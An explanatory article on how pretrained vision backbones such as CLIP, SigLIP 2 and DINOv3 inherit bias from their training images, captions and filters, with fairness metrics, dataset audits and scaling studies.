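# Bias that pretrained vision backbones inherit from their training data, and how it is audited and corrected

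## What is a pretrained vision backbone, and what counts as bias in one?

A pretrained vision backbone is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, that other models can use instead of raw pixels. A company or research lab trains the backbone once, on millions or billions of images. Other people download it and build on it, for example to sort product photographs or read X-rays, and they rarely see the training images. If those images show few homes outside rich countries, or show one gender mostly in certain jobs, the features may carry that skew into classifiers whose builders never intended it, an effect researchers call bias transfer.

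The backbone usually extracts features from an image, and a smaller part called the head turns them into an answer for one task (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023, *Battle of the Backbones*). For classification, the backbone produces a single list of features per image. For finding objects within an image, it produces a grid of lists, one for each small patch.

Few teams train a backbone themselves, mainly because it takes so much computation. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report in *DINOv3* that training the largest model in Meta's DINOv3 family took 61,440 GPU-hours, or ten days on the 256 GPUs they used. The whole project took about 9 million GPU-hours, nearly 150 times as much. The images are just as hard to obtain. The team selected 1.689 billion from about 17 billion that Instagram users had posted publicly.

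Using a finished backbone takes fewer resources than pretraining one. According to Goldblum and colleagues, it reduces the amount of task data a team needs and shortens training. Siméoni and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce the features of their 6.7-billion-parameter model, and the smallest, with 21 million parameters, can run on a laptop. Over more than 1,500 training runs, Goldblum and colleagues found that backbones that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, which gives teams a reason to choose the same few. A skew in one popular backbone can then affect many products.

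### How backbones learn

The oldest method relies on human labels. People sort photographs into fixed categories, the network learns to predict the category, and developers then discard the final layer and keep the rest. The standard example is ConvNeXt, a 2022 network design, trained on the roughly 21,000 categories of the ImageNet-21k collection. It was among the best in the 2023 comparison by Goldblum and colleagues. The method has since lost ground, and *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) no longer lists it among the dominant approaches to general-purpose pretraining.

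Siméoni and colleagues compared ConvNeXt networks trained on labels with networks of the same design trained to copy DINOv3. The smallest copy scored slightly lower than its label-trained counterpart on ordinary ImageNet photographs (86.6% against 87.3%), but much higher on cartoons, sculptures and other artistic renditions of objects (73.7% against 45.0%). So two networks with the same architecture can learn very different features. The copies also learned indirectly from a far larger image collection, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

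DINOv3 is the current example of image-only self-supervision, which needs no labels. Cao and colleagues describe this type of training as using two versions of the network, a student and a teacher. The teacher processes the whole picture, while the student processes a crop of it or a version with some patches hidden. Training adjusts the student until its output matches the teacher's, and the teacher's weights are updated as a running average of the student's.

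The third method matches images with captions. A second network, the text encoder, turns each caption into a list of numbers in the same space as the image features. OpenAI's CLIP made the approach popular in 2021. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that CLIP learned from about 400 million image–text pairs from the web, with a training objective that moves each image closer to its own caption and further from the others. The current example is Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2. In *SigLIP 2* (2025), Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues describe training it on a dataset of 10 billion images, using up to 2,048 of Google's own chips. For every possible pairing of image and text in a batch, the model predicts whether the text belongs to the image. A batch has about 32,000 pairs, so each training step involves roughly a billion predictions, and the correct answer to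 nearly all of them is no.

These families overlap. SigLIP 2 adds the student-and-teacher exercise for the last fifth of its training, and Siméoni and colleagues fitted a text encoder to one of their DINOv3 models after training it. A backbone's method name is therefore only a rough guide to what shaped its features.

### How people use them

A backbone with a text encoder can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user lists the class names, the text encoder turns each name into numbers, and the model picks the class whose numbers are closest to the image's features. The large SigLIP 2 model classifies 82.5% of ImageNet's test images correctly this way at its lowest resolution. Since the user supplies no training images, the backbone's bias affects the predictions directly.

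Another option is to keep the backbone frozen, with its weights fixed, and train only a new head on its features. The simplest head is a linear probe, which computes

score = w · f(x) + b

where f(x) is the feature list for image x, and training sets only the weights w and the constant b. The large DINOv3 model produces 1,024 features, so a yes-or-no classifier of this type has 1,025 adjustable numbers on top of some 300 million fixed ones. Full fine-tuning, by contrast, lets training on the task's data change all of the backbone's weights. A linear head can reweight the features it receives, whereas fine-tuning can alter the features themselves, and for that reason the same bias may fare differently under the two.

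Some projects keep the backbone frozen and others fine-tune it. Two projects from 2026 made different choices with the same large DINOv3 model. *RootQuantV2* (2026) describes a system that estimates the length and surface area of plant roots from underground photographs. It trains small modules alongside a frozen backbone, and unfreezing the top layers brought no improvement. *Foreseeing the Invisible* (2026) is about completing images of fossil leaves. Its frozen backbone filled in only a generic rounded outline, and recovering the edge of the particular specimen required full fine-tuning.

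Chatbots that accept images often contain a frozen backbone too. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 such systems from 70 vision backbones and three language models, without changing the backbones' weights. Some newer models have no separate vision encoder, including Gemma 4 12B, which *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) covers.

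### Two senses of bias

"Bias" needs a narrower definition here, because specialists also use the word for things that harm nobody. Engineers call the constant b in the formula above a bias. Statisticians use the term for the difference between an estimator's average result and the true value. When Siméoni and colleagues write that self-supervised features are "not biased toward any specific supervision or task", they mean that no particular set of labels shaped the features, and they are not making a claim about who appears in the Instagram pictures.

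Bias also differs from inaccuracy. A classifier that is right 60% of the time for every group performs poorly but evenly. Tschannen and colleagues report that a large SigLIP 2 model recognises 55.2% of the household objects in Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes at many income levels. That figure measures overall accuracy, and a breakdown by income is needed to show whether the model is less accurate for homes at some income levels than at others.

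*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) uses the two remaining senses of bias. One is spurious correlation, a link between a label and some other attribute that holds in the training data but that predictions should not rely on. One of the paper's examples is the label for bags under the eyes in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. If the label appears more often with one gender in the training data, a classifier can learn to predict it from gender instead of from the eyes, and will then apply it to people of that gender who have no bags.

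The attribute does not have to be social. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced two widely used test cases. In Waterbirds, the label is the type of bird and the misleading attribute is the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the CelebA version, the label is hair colour and the misleading attribute is gender, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. A network can learn to rely on the background or on gender by the same process, so experiments on backgrounds can teach something about demographic bias.

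Underrepresentation means that a group or type of appearance is rare in the data, so the model handles it worse. Wang and Russakovsky take their example from earlier work on household objects, where recognition systems did worse on items from poorer homes. Bar soap, for instance, is harder for them to recognise as soap than a pump bottle is. The classifier fails here because its training data has too few examples of the right cue, not because it learned a misleading one.

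The two overlap in practice, since a strong correlation has few exceptions. Waterbirds on land, for example, are exceptions to the pattern and also a tiny minority of the data.

Researchers look for either sort of bias at two points. They call it intrinsic when they measure it in the backbone's own features or zero-shot output, and downstream when they measure it in the finished classifier's predictions. Tschannen and colleagues measured intrinsic bias by testing whether a backbone associates random images, such as pictures of cars, with "men" or with "women". One version of the first SigLIP associated the images with "men" more than 85% of the time. Neither label is correct for a picture of a car, so an accuracy score would not reveal this bias.

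### Four measures that can disagree

Y is the true label, Ŷ is the prediction, and A is the sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as gender that predictions should not depend on.

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. In the Waterbirds and CelebA tests, the groups are the four combinations of label and attribute. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) calls it the main metric in this literature, because average accuracy can stay high even when accuracy on a small group is low. Later work, such as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), still reports both metrics.

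The false positive rate gap compares how often each group wrongly receives a label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1)

The bias in a fine-tuned classifier can be large. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned one backbone on 1,024 CelebA images, arranged so that women made up only 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. The resulting classifier's false positive rate was about 46 percentage points higher for men than for women.

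The other two measures come from work on decisions such as lending. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give the formal versions. Demographic parity asks that each group receive a given prediction at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equalized odds asks for equal rates among people or images with the same true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for both y = 0 and y = 1

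The case y = 0 is the condition that the false positive rate gap is zero. The case y = 1 concerns true positives, the images correctly given the label.

Now take an invented classifier that tags photographs containing soap, and test it on 100 photographs from richer households and 100 from poorer ones.

| | Richer households | Poorer households |
|---|---|---|
| Soap present, tagged | 45 | 48 |
| Soap present, missed | 5 | 32 |
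| No soap, wrongly tagged | 5 | 2 |
| No soap, left untagged | 45 | 18 |

The four measures then come out as follows.

| Measure | Richer households | Poorer households | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (share tagged) | 50/100 = 50% | 50/100 = 50% | Holds exactly |
| False positive rate gap | 5/50 = 10% | 2/20 = 10% | Zero |
| Equalized odds (adds the true positive rate) | 45/50 = 90% | 48/80 = 60% | Fails by 30 points |
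| Worst-group accuracy (lower of soap and no soap) | 90% | 60% | 60% |

This classifier misses two in five of the soaps in poorer homes and one in ten in richer homes, yet it shows no bias by either demographic parity or the false positive rate gap. Parity holds because more of the poorer households' photographs contain soap, but the classifier finds less of it, and the two differences cancel out. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection to parity in general, and note that the situation can arise naturally when one group is underrepresented in the training data. The false positive rate gap shows no bias because all of the extra errors are misses. It suits spurious correlations, where the classifier adds a label because of gender or background. For underrepresentation, Wang and Russakovsky instead use a score that reflects how well the model ranks true examples of the underrepresented type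 above everything else.

With a perfect classifier, the measures would disagree in the opposite direction. It would tag 50 photographs from the richer homes and 80 from the poorer ones, breaking demographic parity by 30 points. The ratio of the two rates, 0.625, would fall below even the four-fifths minimum in a US hiring guideline. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) explains that demographic parity is a stricter form of that rule. A classifier that tagged nothing would satisfy parity and equalized odds and have no false positive rate gap, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

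When a task has reliable true labels, a biased model is unlikely to score well on both equalized odds and worst-group accuracy. Parity makes more sense where no true label exists, as with the cars. The false positive rate also depends on the score threshold for applying a label, so comparing two models' rates means little unless both thresholds are set by the same rule.

All four measures use only the labels, the predictions and the group membership. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for any test of this kind, different causes can produce identical numbers. The 30-point gap in the soap example could come from the backbone, from the photographs used to train the head, or from both. Telling these apart takes an experiment that changes either the backbone or the photographs and holds the other fixed.

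The measures also need a group label for every image, and in pictures of people, someone other than the person pictured usually supplies it. Wang and Russakovsky take gender from the "Male" annotation in CelebA and from gendered words in the captions of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Their labels generally treat gender as binary, which Wang and Russakovsky acknowledge is harmful in itself. Race labels in face datasets also tend to record what an annotator saw in a photograph. In most of this research, a reported gap between women and men is therefore a gap between people an annotator or caption writer perceived as women and those they perceived as men, and it is only as reliable as those perceptions.

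## How does the choice of pretraining images shape what a backbone learns?

A backbone learns from whatever pictures its developers could collect in bulk, and the early collections came mostly from rich Western countries. The standard collection was ImageNet, first released in 2009. Its 2012 version holds about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. *No Classification without Representation* (2017) examined where the pictures came from in ImageNet and in Open Images, a collection of about 9 million. The United States and Great Britain were among the top sources of both. In Open Images, almost a third of the pictures with a known location came from the United States, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%.

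Two years later, *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) tested six object-recognition systems on photographs of 117 types of household item from Dollar Street and found a substantial accuracy gap between richer and poorer homes in all six. The gap fits the skew in the training images but does not prove that the skew caused it, since photographs from poorer homes may be harder to recognize for other reasons, such as dim lighting.

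Collections scraped from the web are far larger but still geographically skewed. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) profiled three of them with English captions (Re-LAION, DataComp and Conceptual Captions). The study sampled up to a million captions mentioning each of 20 common things, such as houses, roads and flags. A language model picked out place names, looked them up in a geographical database and inferred the country. Of the captions that name a place, 48% refer to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. African countries account for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. A country's share correlates strongly with the size of its economy (0.82) but only weakly with its population.

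Some of this geographic imbalance comes from using English captions. Among Re-LAION's Spanish captions, South America's share is 26.4%. Having more pictures of a country also doesn't always mean having more varied ones. Norway appears more often than Mexico, but its pictures are more alike, and many show mountains and bridges.

These percentages depend on the method, because more than half of the captions name no place. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) counted only country names and the matching adjectives in a related collection, and got a different ranking, with China first, France second, the United States third and the United Kingdom eleventh. A caption that mentions London but not Britain counts for the United Kingdom under the first method and for no country under the second. Both teams found Africa and South America underrepresented,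 and that finding is more reliable than any exact ranking.

### Who appears in LAION-400M

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million image–text pairs, and the open-source project OpenCLIP has released several CLIP models trained on it. Outsiders can therefore compare these models with their training data, which they cannot do for OpenAI's original CLIP because its training data is private.

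Girrbach and colleagues used software to label the people in the collection. LAION distributes links, some of which no longer worked, so the team used the 375.7 million image-text pairs it could still download. A detector drew about 276.8 million boxes around what it identified as people. The team then discarded any box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels did not reliably match human labels below that size. This left 199,931,986 boxes in about 107.5 million images.

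For gender, three vision-language models sorted a sample of 3 million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". The team kept 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which had received the same label from all three models, and fine-tuned a SigLIP backbone on them to label the rest. They built the race and ethnicity classifier similarly, with seven groups plus "unclear". Its training examples came from images whose captions mention a country or term associated with each group.

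The gender classifier was right on 97.2% of its own test images, but those were mostly easy cases on which three models had already agreed. On two outside datasets it scored 95% and 90%. The race labels are much less reliable. People often disagree about them, and the classifier does about as well as a person. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, its agreement with two people who labelled 648 images by hand averaged 0.638, and the two people's agreement with each other was 0.654.

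About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. Women make up roughly 45% of the boxes with a clear gender. This is close to the figure for ImageNet, where Dulhanty and Wong estimated in 2019 that 42% of faces appeared female, according to Girrbach and colleagues. White people appear in about 28% of the boxes, four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. More than half of the boxes have no clear race label. The team ran the same classifiers on Conceptual Captions and found a similar mix.

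Only 17% of the images show both men and women, so when a word such as "engineer" appears in the caption of a picture of people, those people are usually all of one gender. Because the caption describes the whole picture, CLIP can learn from many such examples to link the word to that gender.

To look for harmful links, the team collected all images whose captions contain any of 63 words about crime. For each group they calculated

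relative change = (group's share of the crime-word images ÷ group's share of all images) − 1

A group that made up 5% of all images and 10% of the images with crime words would score +100%. Men scored +57%, Black people +51% and Middle Eastern people +206%, so Middle Eastern people's share of the crime-word images was about three times their share of the whole collection. Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian people scored between +13% and +20%, and White and East Asian people scored −22%.

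The count measures only how often a person and a word appear together, so the caption might describe a victim, a police officer or an actor. The race classifier may also be responding partly to surroundings, since it was trained on pictures selected by country. The team noticed that the gender classifier relied on clothing when a person was mostly hidden. The Middle Eastern figure is so large that labelling errors alone seem unlikely to explain it, but its exact size is less reliable than the figure for men.

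Other measures give different results. Among captions with a positive or negative tone, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women. But a hate-speech detector gave higher scores to captions for women, and many of its highest scores were for sexual content.

### From the data to the model

A skew in the data matters here only if the backbone learns it. Girrbach and colleagues tested whether this happens with gender skew, using two lists of words for social roles, occupations and traits. They kept only words that appear at least 100 times in the captions, which left 2,261 from the larger list and 356 from the smaller.

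For each word, they first measured the data. They found every caption containing the word, kept those whose pictures show only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. Next they measured the model. They compared CLIP's numbers for the word with its features for a set of pictures of women (F) and a set of pictures of men (M), and computed

d(c) = [average similarity of c to F − average similarity of c to M] ÷ standard deviation of the similarities

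where c is the word. A positive score means that CLIP places the word closer to women, and a negative score means closer to men. Each word now had two numbers, one from the captions and one from the model. The last step was to plot one against the other and fit a straight line.

The line fitted well, with an R² of 0.71 on test images from LAION-400M and 0.57 and 0.64 on two other image sets. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models, though the smaller word list gave a weaker fit. The paper's summary that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of gender bias is based on these results.

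Using the line to predict CLIP's score for each word makes the squared errors about 60–70% smaller than guessing the average score every time. The captions therefore predict much of the variation in how CLIP links different words to women or men. The percentage does not mean that 60–70% of the bias comes from the data and the rest from the training method.

R² also doesn't measure how large the bias is. A model that doubled every skew in its data, or shifted every word towards men by the same amount, would still fit a straight line perfectly. Something like this shift does seem to occur in CLIP, where words that appear about equally often with women and with men tend to be closer to men.

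The result is a correlation because nobody changed the captions and retrained the model to see whether its associations changed too. The model's associations could also match the captions because CLIP learned the gender association of "nurse" indirectly, from other words that often appear beside it. A CLIP trained on a different web collection might also fit LAION's captions nearly as well, since such collections resemble one another. Still, a causal link is the most natural explanation, because the data came before the model and CLIP's training directly rewards matching pictures with their captions. Experiments that rebalance the data, covered later, can test this link more directly.

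The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who are not White. The figures of +51% and +206% therefore describe the captions, and this work does not establish how much of either skew reached CLIP. For gender, all the crime words except "felony" lean towards men in both the data and the model. Within that small set, however, the strength of the lean in the captions was only weakly related to its strength in CLIP.

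### Does scale help?

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) examines whether more data or a larger model corrects the skewed features that skewed data can produce. It tests 194 public models that match images with text, all zero-shot. The models have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and their 24 training datasets range from 13 million to 12.8 billion samples.

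One test was the CelebA hair-colour task, where gender is the misleading attribute. A harder test, UrbanCars, has two misleading attributes, the background and an added object. Each image shows a car pasted onto a city or country background with an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The model has to classify the car as a city type, such as a compact, or a country type, such as a pickup. To do well on every combination of car, background and object, it must recognise a pickup even on a city street next to a traffic light.

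The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that two rankings match exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Model size predicts ordinary accuracy well but barely predicts performance on UrbanCars. This may be because larger models make better use of context, which helps only when the background fits the car. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 on pictures where both the background and the accompanying object fit the car, and 0.16 where both conflicted with it. Changing the text prompts raised the overall UrbanCars correlation from 0.05 to 0.19, so the relationship is weak rather than absent.

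Large models also tend to have different training data from small ones, so Sarridis and colleagues made 26 comparisons in which only the model's size changed. The larger model had higher ImageNet accuracy in 25 of them. On UrbanCars, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average, but it was higher in 12 comparisons and lower in 13. One SigLIP 2 model scored 82.4%, while the next larger one, trained on the same data, scored 34.4%. Because the results vary so much, the average fall is poor evidence that larger models are more biased. It is safer to conclude that increasing a model's size does not reliably improve worst-group accuracy.

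The team also credits careful selection of training data with gains of up to 25 points. That figure comes from UrbanCars, where models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated collection, scored 78.7% and models trained on an uncurated web crawl of similar size scored 54.1%. But the two sets of models also differ in design. DataComp, a filtered subset of a larger pool called CommonPool, allows a closer comparison. At a billion samples, models trained on the filtered and unfiltered versions both scored 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on CelebA those trained on the filtered version scored 81.1%, against 52.7% for the others. Curation probably helps with some shortcuts, but 25 points looks like the high end of the likely gain.

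In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about curation. They studied 131 CLIP models with an association test similar to the one for LAION-400M, but it compares two groups with pleasant and unpleasant words or pictures. For example, the test gives a positive score for age if the model places young people closer to pleasant things than it places old people. They ran 26 of these tests on each model, covering race, gender and age as well as two harmless comparisons, flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons.

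A regression on all 3,406 scores then separated the possible influences. The choice of training collection had a significant effect. Model size, architecture and the amount of data did not. The highest scores belonged to models trained on the DFN collections, for which a neural network had selected well-matched image–text pairs. Their scores were 0.61 above those of models trained on Conceptual Captions, whose makers had replaced people's names with a generic word. (The next section covers such choices in more detail.)

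DFN data ranks worst here, while in the 194-model study one DFN collection had the highest average worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Both results can be right. On CelebA, a model that is better at recognising blond hair will find more blond men, whatever it associates with men in general. The association test has no correct answers, so better recognition does not lower the score and may even raise it. The regression also pools all the tests, including those on flowers and insects, and the models that performed best on ordinary tasks tended to have the strongest harmless associations. Part of DFN's high score may therefore reflect harmless associations, such as flowers being pleasant.

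The finding about data size has its own weakness, because Ghate and colleagues could only use existing collections, which differ in many ways besides size. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by drawing random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion image–text pairs from a new collection of 100 billion. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so only the number of different examples changed, and models trained on the smallest subset went through it 100 times.

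Increasing the pretraining data from 10 billion to 100 billion images made little difference on standard tests such as ImageNet, but it helped the models learn what different parts of the world look like. With ten examples of each place, the medium-sized model identified where Dollar Street photographs were taken with 41.7% accuracy, up from 35.9%. The results for bias were less encouraging.

| Measure | Model | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
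|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random image matched to "male" over "female" (%) | Small | 83.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| | Medium | 88.2 | 86.4 | 85.5 |
| | Large | 86.8 | 85.0 | 86.6 |
| Accuracy gap by household income, Dollar Street (points) | Small | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| | Medium | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| | Large | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| Accuracy gap by world region, GeoDE (points) | Small | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
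| | Medium | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| | Large | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The preference for "male" stayed near 85%, and links between gender and occupation, such as "secretary" against "manager", did not weaken. Wang and colleagues conclude that more data reduces gaps in accuracy between groups. On GeoDE, a collection of photographs of objects from different world regions, the gap between regions did narrow at every model size as the data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion examples. The gap between income groups hardly changed, shrinking slightly for two of the models and growing slightly for the third, and it remained about ten times as large as the regional gap.

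Much of this follows from the fact that adding images at random increases the number of each kind but doesn't change their proportions. Telugu, for instance, accounts for about 0.036% of the collection, so the tenfold increase took it from roughly 3.6 million pairs to 36 million. A model can learn a lot from those extra examples, so more data can help with underrepresentation, and the models did improve more in rarely represented languages than in common ones. But more data of the same kind may not weaken a spurious correlation. If two-thirds of the pictures captioned "executive" show men at 10 billion pairs, about two-thirds still do at 100 billion, and the association should stay about the same.

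The income gap fits this account less well, since poorer homes are underrepresented. One possible reason is that the largest model's overall accuracy on Dollar Street objects rose by only about one point between 10 billion and 100 billion training examples, so there was little improvement to share among income groups.

More data can also make a particular bias worse. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP models trained on LAION-400M with models of the same design trained on LAION-2B, which has about 2 billion image-text pairs. They used portraits of 597 people who had stated their own race and gender, all with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts. Each model matched every portrait to one of eight labels: "human being", "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". The table shows how often two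 of the models labelled men "criminal".

| Group | Smaller model, 400 million | Smaller model, 2 billion | Larger model, 400 million | Larger model, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% | 49% | 12% | 77% |
| Latino men | 84% | 38% | 2% | 71% |
| White men | 63% | 27% | 8% | 61% |
| Asian men | 42% | 10% | 0% | 29% |

The same change in data lowered the rate for the smaller model (about 150 million parameters) and raised it steeply for the larger one (about 430 million). For Black men, the extra data mostly switched the larger model from one derogatory label to another. Its preference for "criminal" rose by 63 points, while its preference for "suspicious person" fell by 65 and "human being" gained one. For White women, by contrast, "human being" lost 56 points.

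Birhane and colleagues warn that a different list of labels or a synonym for "human being" could reverse such results. Only one of the larger designs was available in versions trained on both collections, so the comparison between model sizes rests on few cases. The collections differ in filtering as well as size. LAION-400M required a picture and its caption to have a similarity score of at least 0.3 from an existing CLIP model, and the curators lowered this threshold to 0.28 for the larger collection.

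## How do labels, captions and filters add biases of their own?

A backbone can learn different things from the same photograph depending on the text paired with it. One training set might label a picture of a woman in a laboratory "chemist", while another might caption it "female scientist at work". A third might leave it out because an automatic filter scored the caption as a poor match. Each of these choices can add a bias that the original pictures did not have.

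### ImageNet's person categories

ImageNet's creators took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges them in a hierarchy. According to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), the creators looked up each concept on several image search engines, then paid online workers to confirm which pictures showed it. The full collection has about 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories, of which 2,832 describe people. The smaller version that most researchers use has 1,000 categories, and only three describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

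WordNet includes slurs and moral judgements, and some of them became ImageNet labels. *Excavating AI* (2019), by Crawford and Paglen, gives examples such as a smiling woman in a bikini labelled "slattern" and a young man with a beer labelled "alcoholic". Crawford and Paglen also built ImageNet Roulette, a website where people could upload a photograph and see how a network trained on ImageNet labelled it. According to Axios' *The world through AI's eye* (2019), some users got "woman" or "person", one got "microeconomist", and many got racist labels.

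Yang and colleagues ran a more systematic audit the same year. Twelve graduate students flagged every person category that was offensive in itself or that, like a religion or sexual orientation, could offend if applied to the wrong person. They flagged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories, and those 1,593 contained 600,040 images. Online workers then rated the other 1,239 from 1 to 5 for how easily the word brings a picture to mind. Only 158 scored 4 or higher, and "policyholder" and "epidemiologist" were among those that scored lower.

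Even for a category that nobody can recognise by sight, a search engine returns the most distinctive pictures it can find. A search for Bahamian people, for instance, brings up people in traditional costume, so a network trained on the results learns to recognise the costume. Categories that passed the audit have the same problem. For example, the pictures for "mother" mostly show women holding children.

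Networks can classify images into such categories quite accurately. Yang and colleagues trained one on 143 of the inoffensive person categories. It scored 63.8% on categories that workers found easy to picture and 53.0% on the rest, while random guessing would score less than 1%. It scored 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because many of the pictures showed old artefacts and no person. High accuracy on a label therefore does not show that the network has learned what the label means.

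ImageNet (2021) later removed 2,702 of the person categories from its download, leaving 130. The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that Crawford and Paglen had welcomed the plan when the team announced it, but questioned how far such technical fixes could resolve the deeper problems. The removal did not change backbones already trained on the old version, or the 1,000-category version of the dataset.

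### One label per image

The 1,000-category version of ImageNet has few categories for people, but many of its images include them, often in the background or holding the object that gives the image its label. Each image has only one label. The workers who checked the images saw one concept at a time and clicked on every image that contained it. A photograph of a man holding a fish could therefore be labeled "fish", and training would reward the network for using anything that helps predict that label, including the man's hands and jacket. If the same photograph were labeled "angler", the network could learn to use the fish as evidence for that label.

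Later studies found that the single label is often too restrictive. In *Are We Done with ImageNet?* (2020), Lucas Beyer and colleagues re-annotated the validation images and found many categories that overlap or that nobody could tell apart by looking. The full collection has the same problem. For example, it has two categories called "bridegroom", one for a man who has recently married and one for a man at his own wedding. The network that Yang and colleagues trained got only 40% of the first kind right, mainly because it confused the two.

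The results also depend on how annotators check the labels. *PASS* (Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2021) cites an attempt to repeat ImageNet's annotation process, in which models' accuracy on the new images was as much as 11–14% lower. This drop shows how sensitive the benchmark is to annotators' choices, but it doesn't measure how many labels are wrong.

Labelling mistakes that follow a stereotype can bias a backbone, whereas random ones would mostly make it less accurate. Yang and colleagues give a reason to expect some stereotyped mistakes, citing research showing that people are more inclined to confirm a label when the picture fits a stereotype. If workers accept a doubtful picture of a male banker more readily than an equally doubtful picture of a female one, their checking makes the banker category more male.

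### What captions mention

Most large image–text collections take their captions from alt text, a description that website owners attach to an image. Its main purpose is to let screen readers describe pictures to people who cannot see them. But *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) points out that many owners write it to attract search engines. On the home pages of the million most popular websites, 22.1% of images had no alt text, and 10.9% of the rest had useless text, such as the word "blank".

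Even careful caption writers leave out what they expect readers to assume, a habit known as reporting bias. People write "green banana" more readily than "yellow banana", although most ripe bananas are yellow. A writer who thinks of surgeons as men may caption a photograph of a man "surgeon" and one of a woman "female surgeon". A network trained on such captions could learn to associate the word "surgeon" alone with men, even if the collection shows male and female surgeons equally often.

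The training objective shows how this happens. For each pairing of an image with a text, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, give the loss used by SigLIP models as

loss = log(1 + exp(z · (b − t · s)))

where s is the similarity between the image's features and the text's, z is 1 if the two belong together and −1 if they do not, and t and b are numbers that the model learns. Training adjusts the network to make the total loss smaller. With t = 10 and b = 5, chosen here for illustration, a matching pair with similarity 0.3 has a loss of 2.13, and raising the similarity to 0.8 cuts the loss to 0.05. For a pair that does not belong together, the same rise in similarity increases the loss from 0.13 to 3.05.

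Suppose a batch contains a picture of a man captioned "surgeon" and a picture of a woman captioned "female surgeon". The caption "surgeon" also fits the woman, but the loss treats it as a wrong match because it isn't her picture's caption, so training pushes the two apart. Over many batches, the word "surgeon" on its own can end up closer to pictures of men, even if half the surgeons in the collection are women. Training also rewards the backbone for extracting gender, because gender helps match each picture to its caption, but it doesn't directly reward extracting attributes that captions never mention.

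This may help explain a result from LAION-400M, where words that appeared equally often with women and men still tended to be closer to men in CLIP. The analysis counted a caption such as "female surgeon" as an ordinary use of "surgeon", so it could not separate the effect of who is in the pictures from that of how captions describe them.

A test by Pouget and colleagues suggests how much caption wording matters. They asked models to find the right caption for each of 3,600 images. On the same images, their English-trained model succeeded 50.6% of the time with captions written in English and 62.7% of the time with captions translated from the other languages in the set. The team found that the non-English captions tended to describe the pictures in more detail.

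### Filters that score the match

Developers discard most of the image-text pairs they collect because so much alt text is useless. Many, like LAION, keep only the pairs whose image and text are similar enough according to an existing CLIP model. The older model's associations can then influence which examples a newer model learns from.

Hong and colleagues audited CLIP filtering on a 12.8-million-pair sample of CommonPool, the unfiltered pool behind DataComp. They used OpenAI's CLIP to keep the best-matching 30% of pairs, as DataComp did, and compared pass rates across groups. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed much less often than captions with other identity words. English text passed 48% of the time, more than any other language. Websites with non-Western country domains mostly had low pass rates, while stock photography sites had the highest of any type.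 Stock pictures are a known source of stereotypes, so the filter may favour some of the material most likely to contain them.

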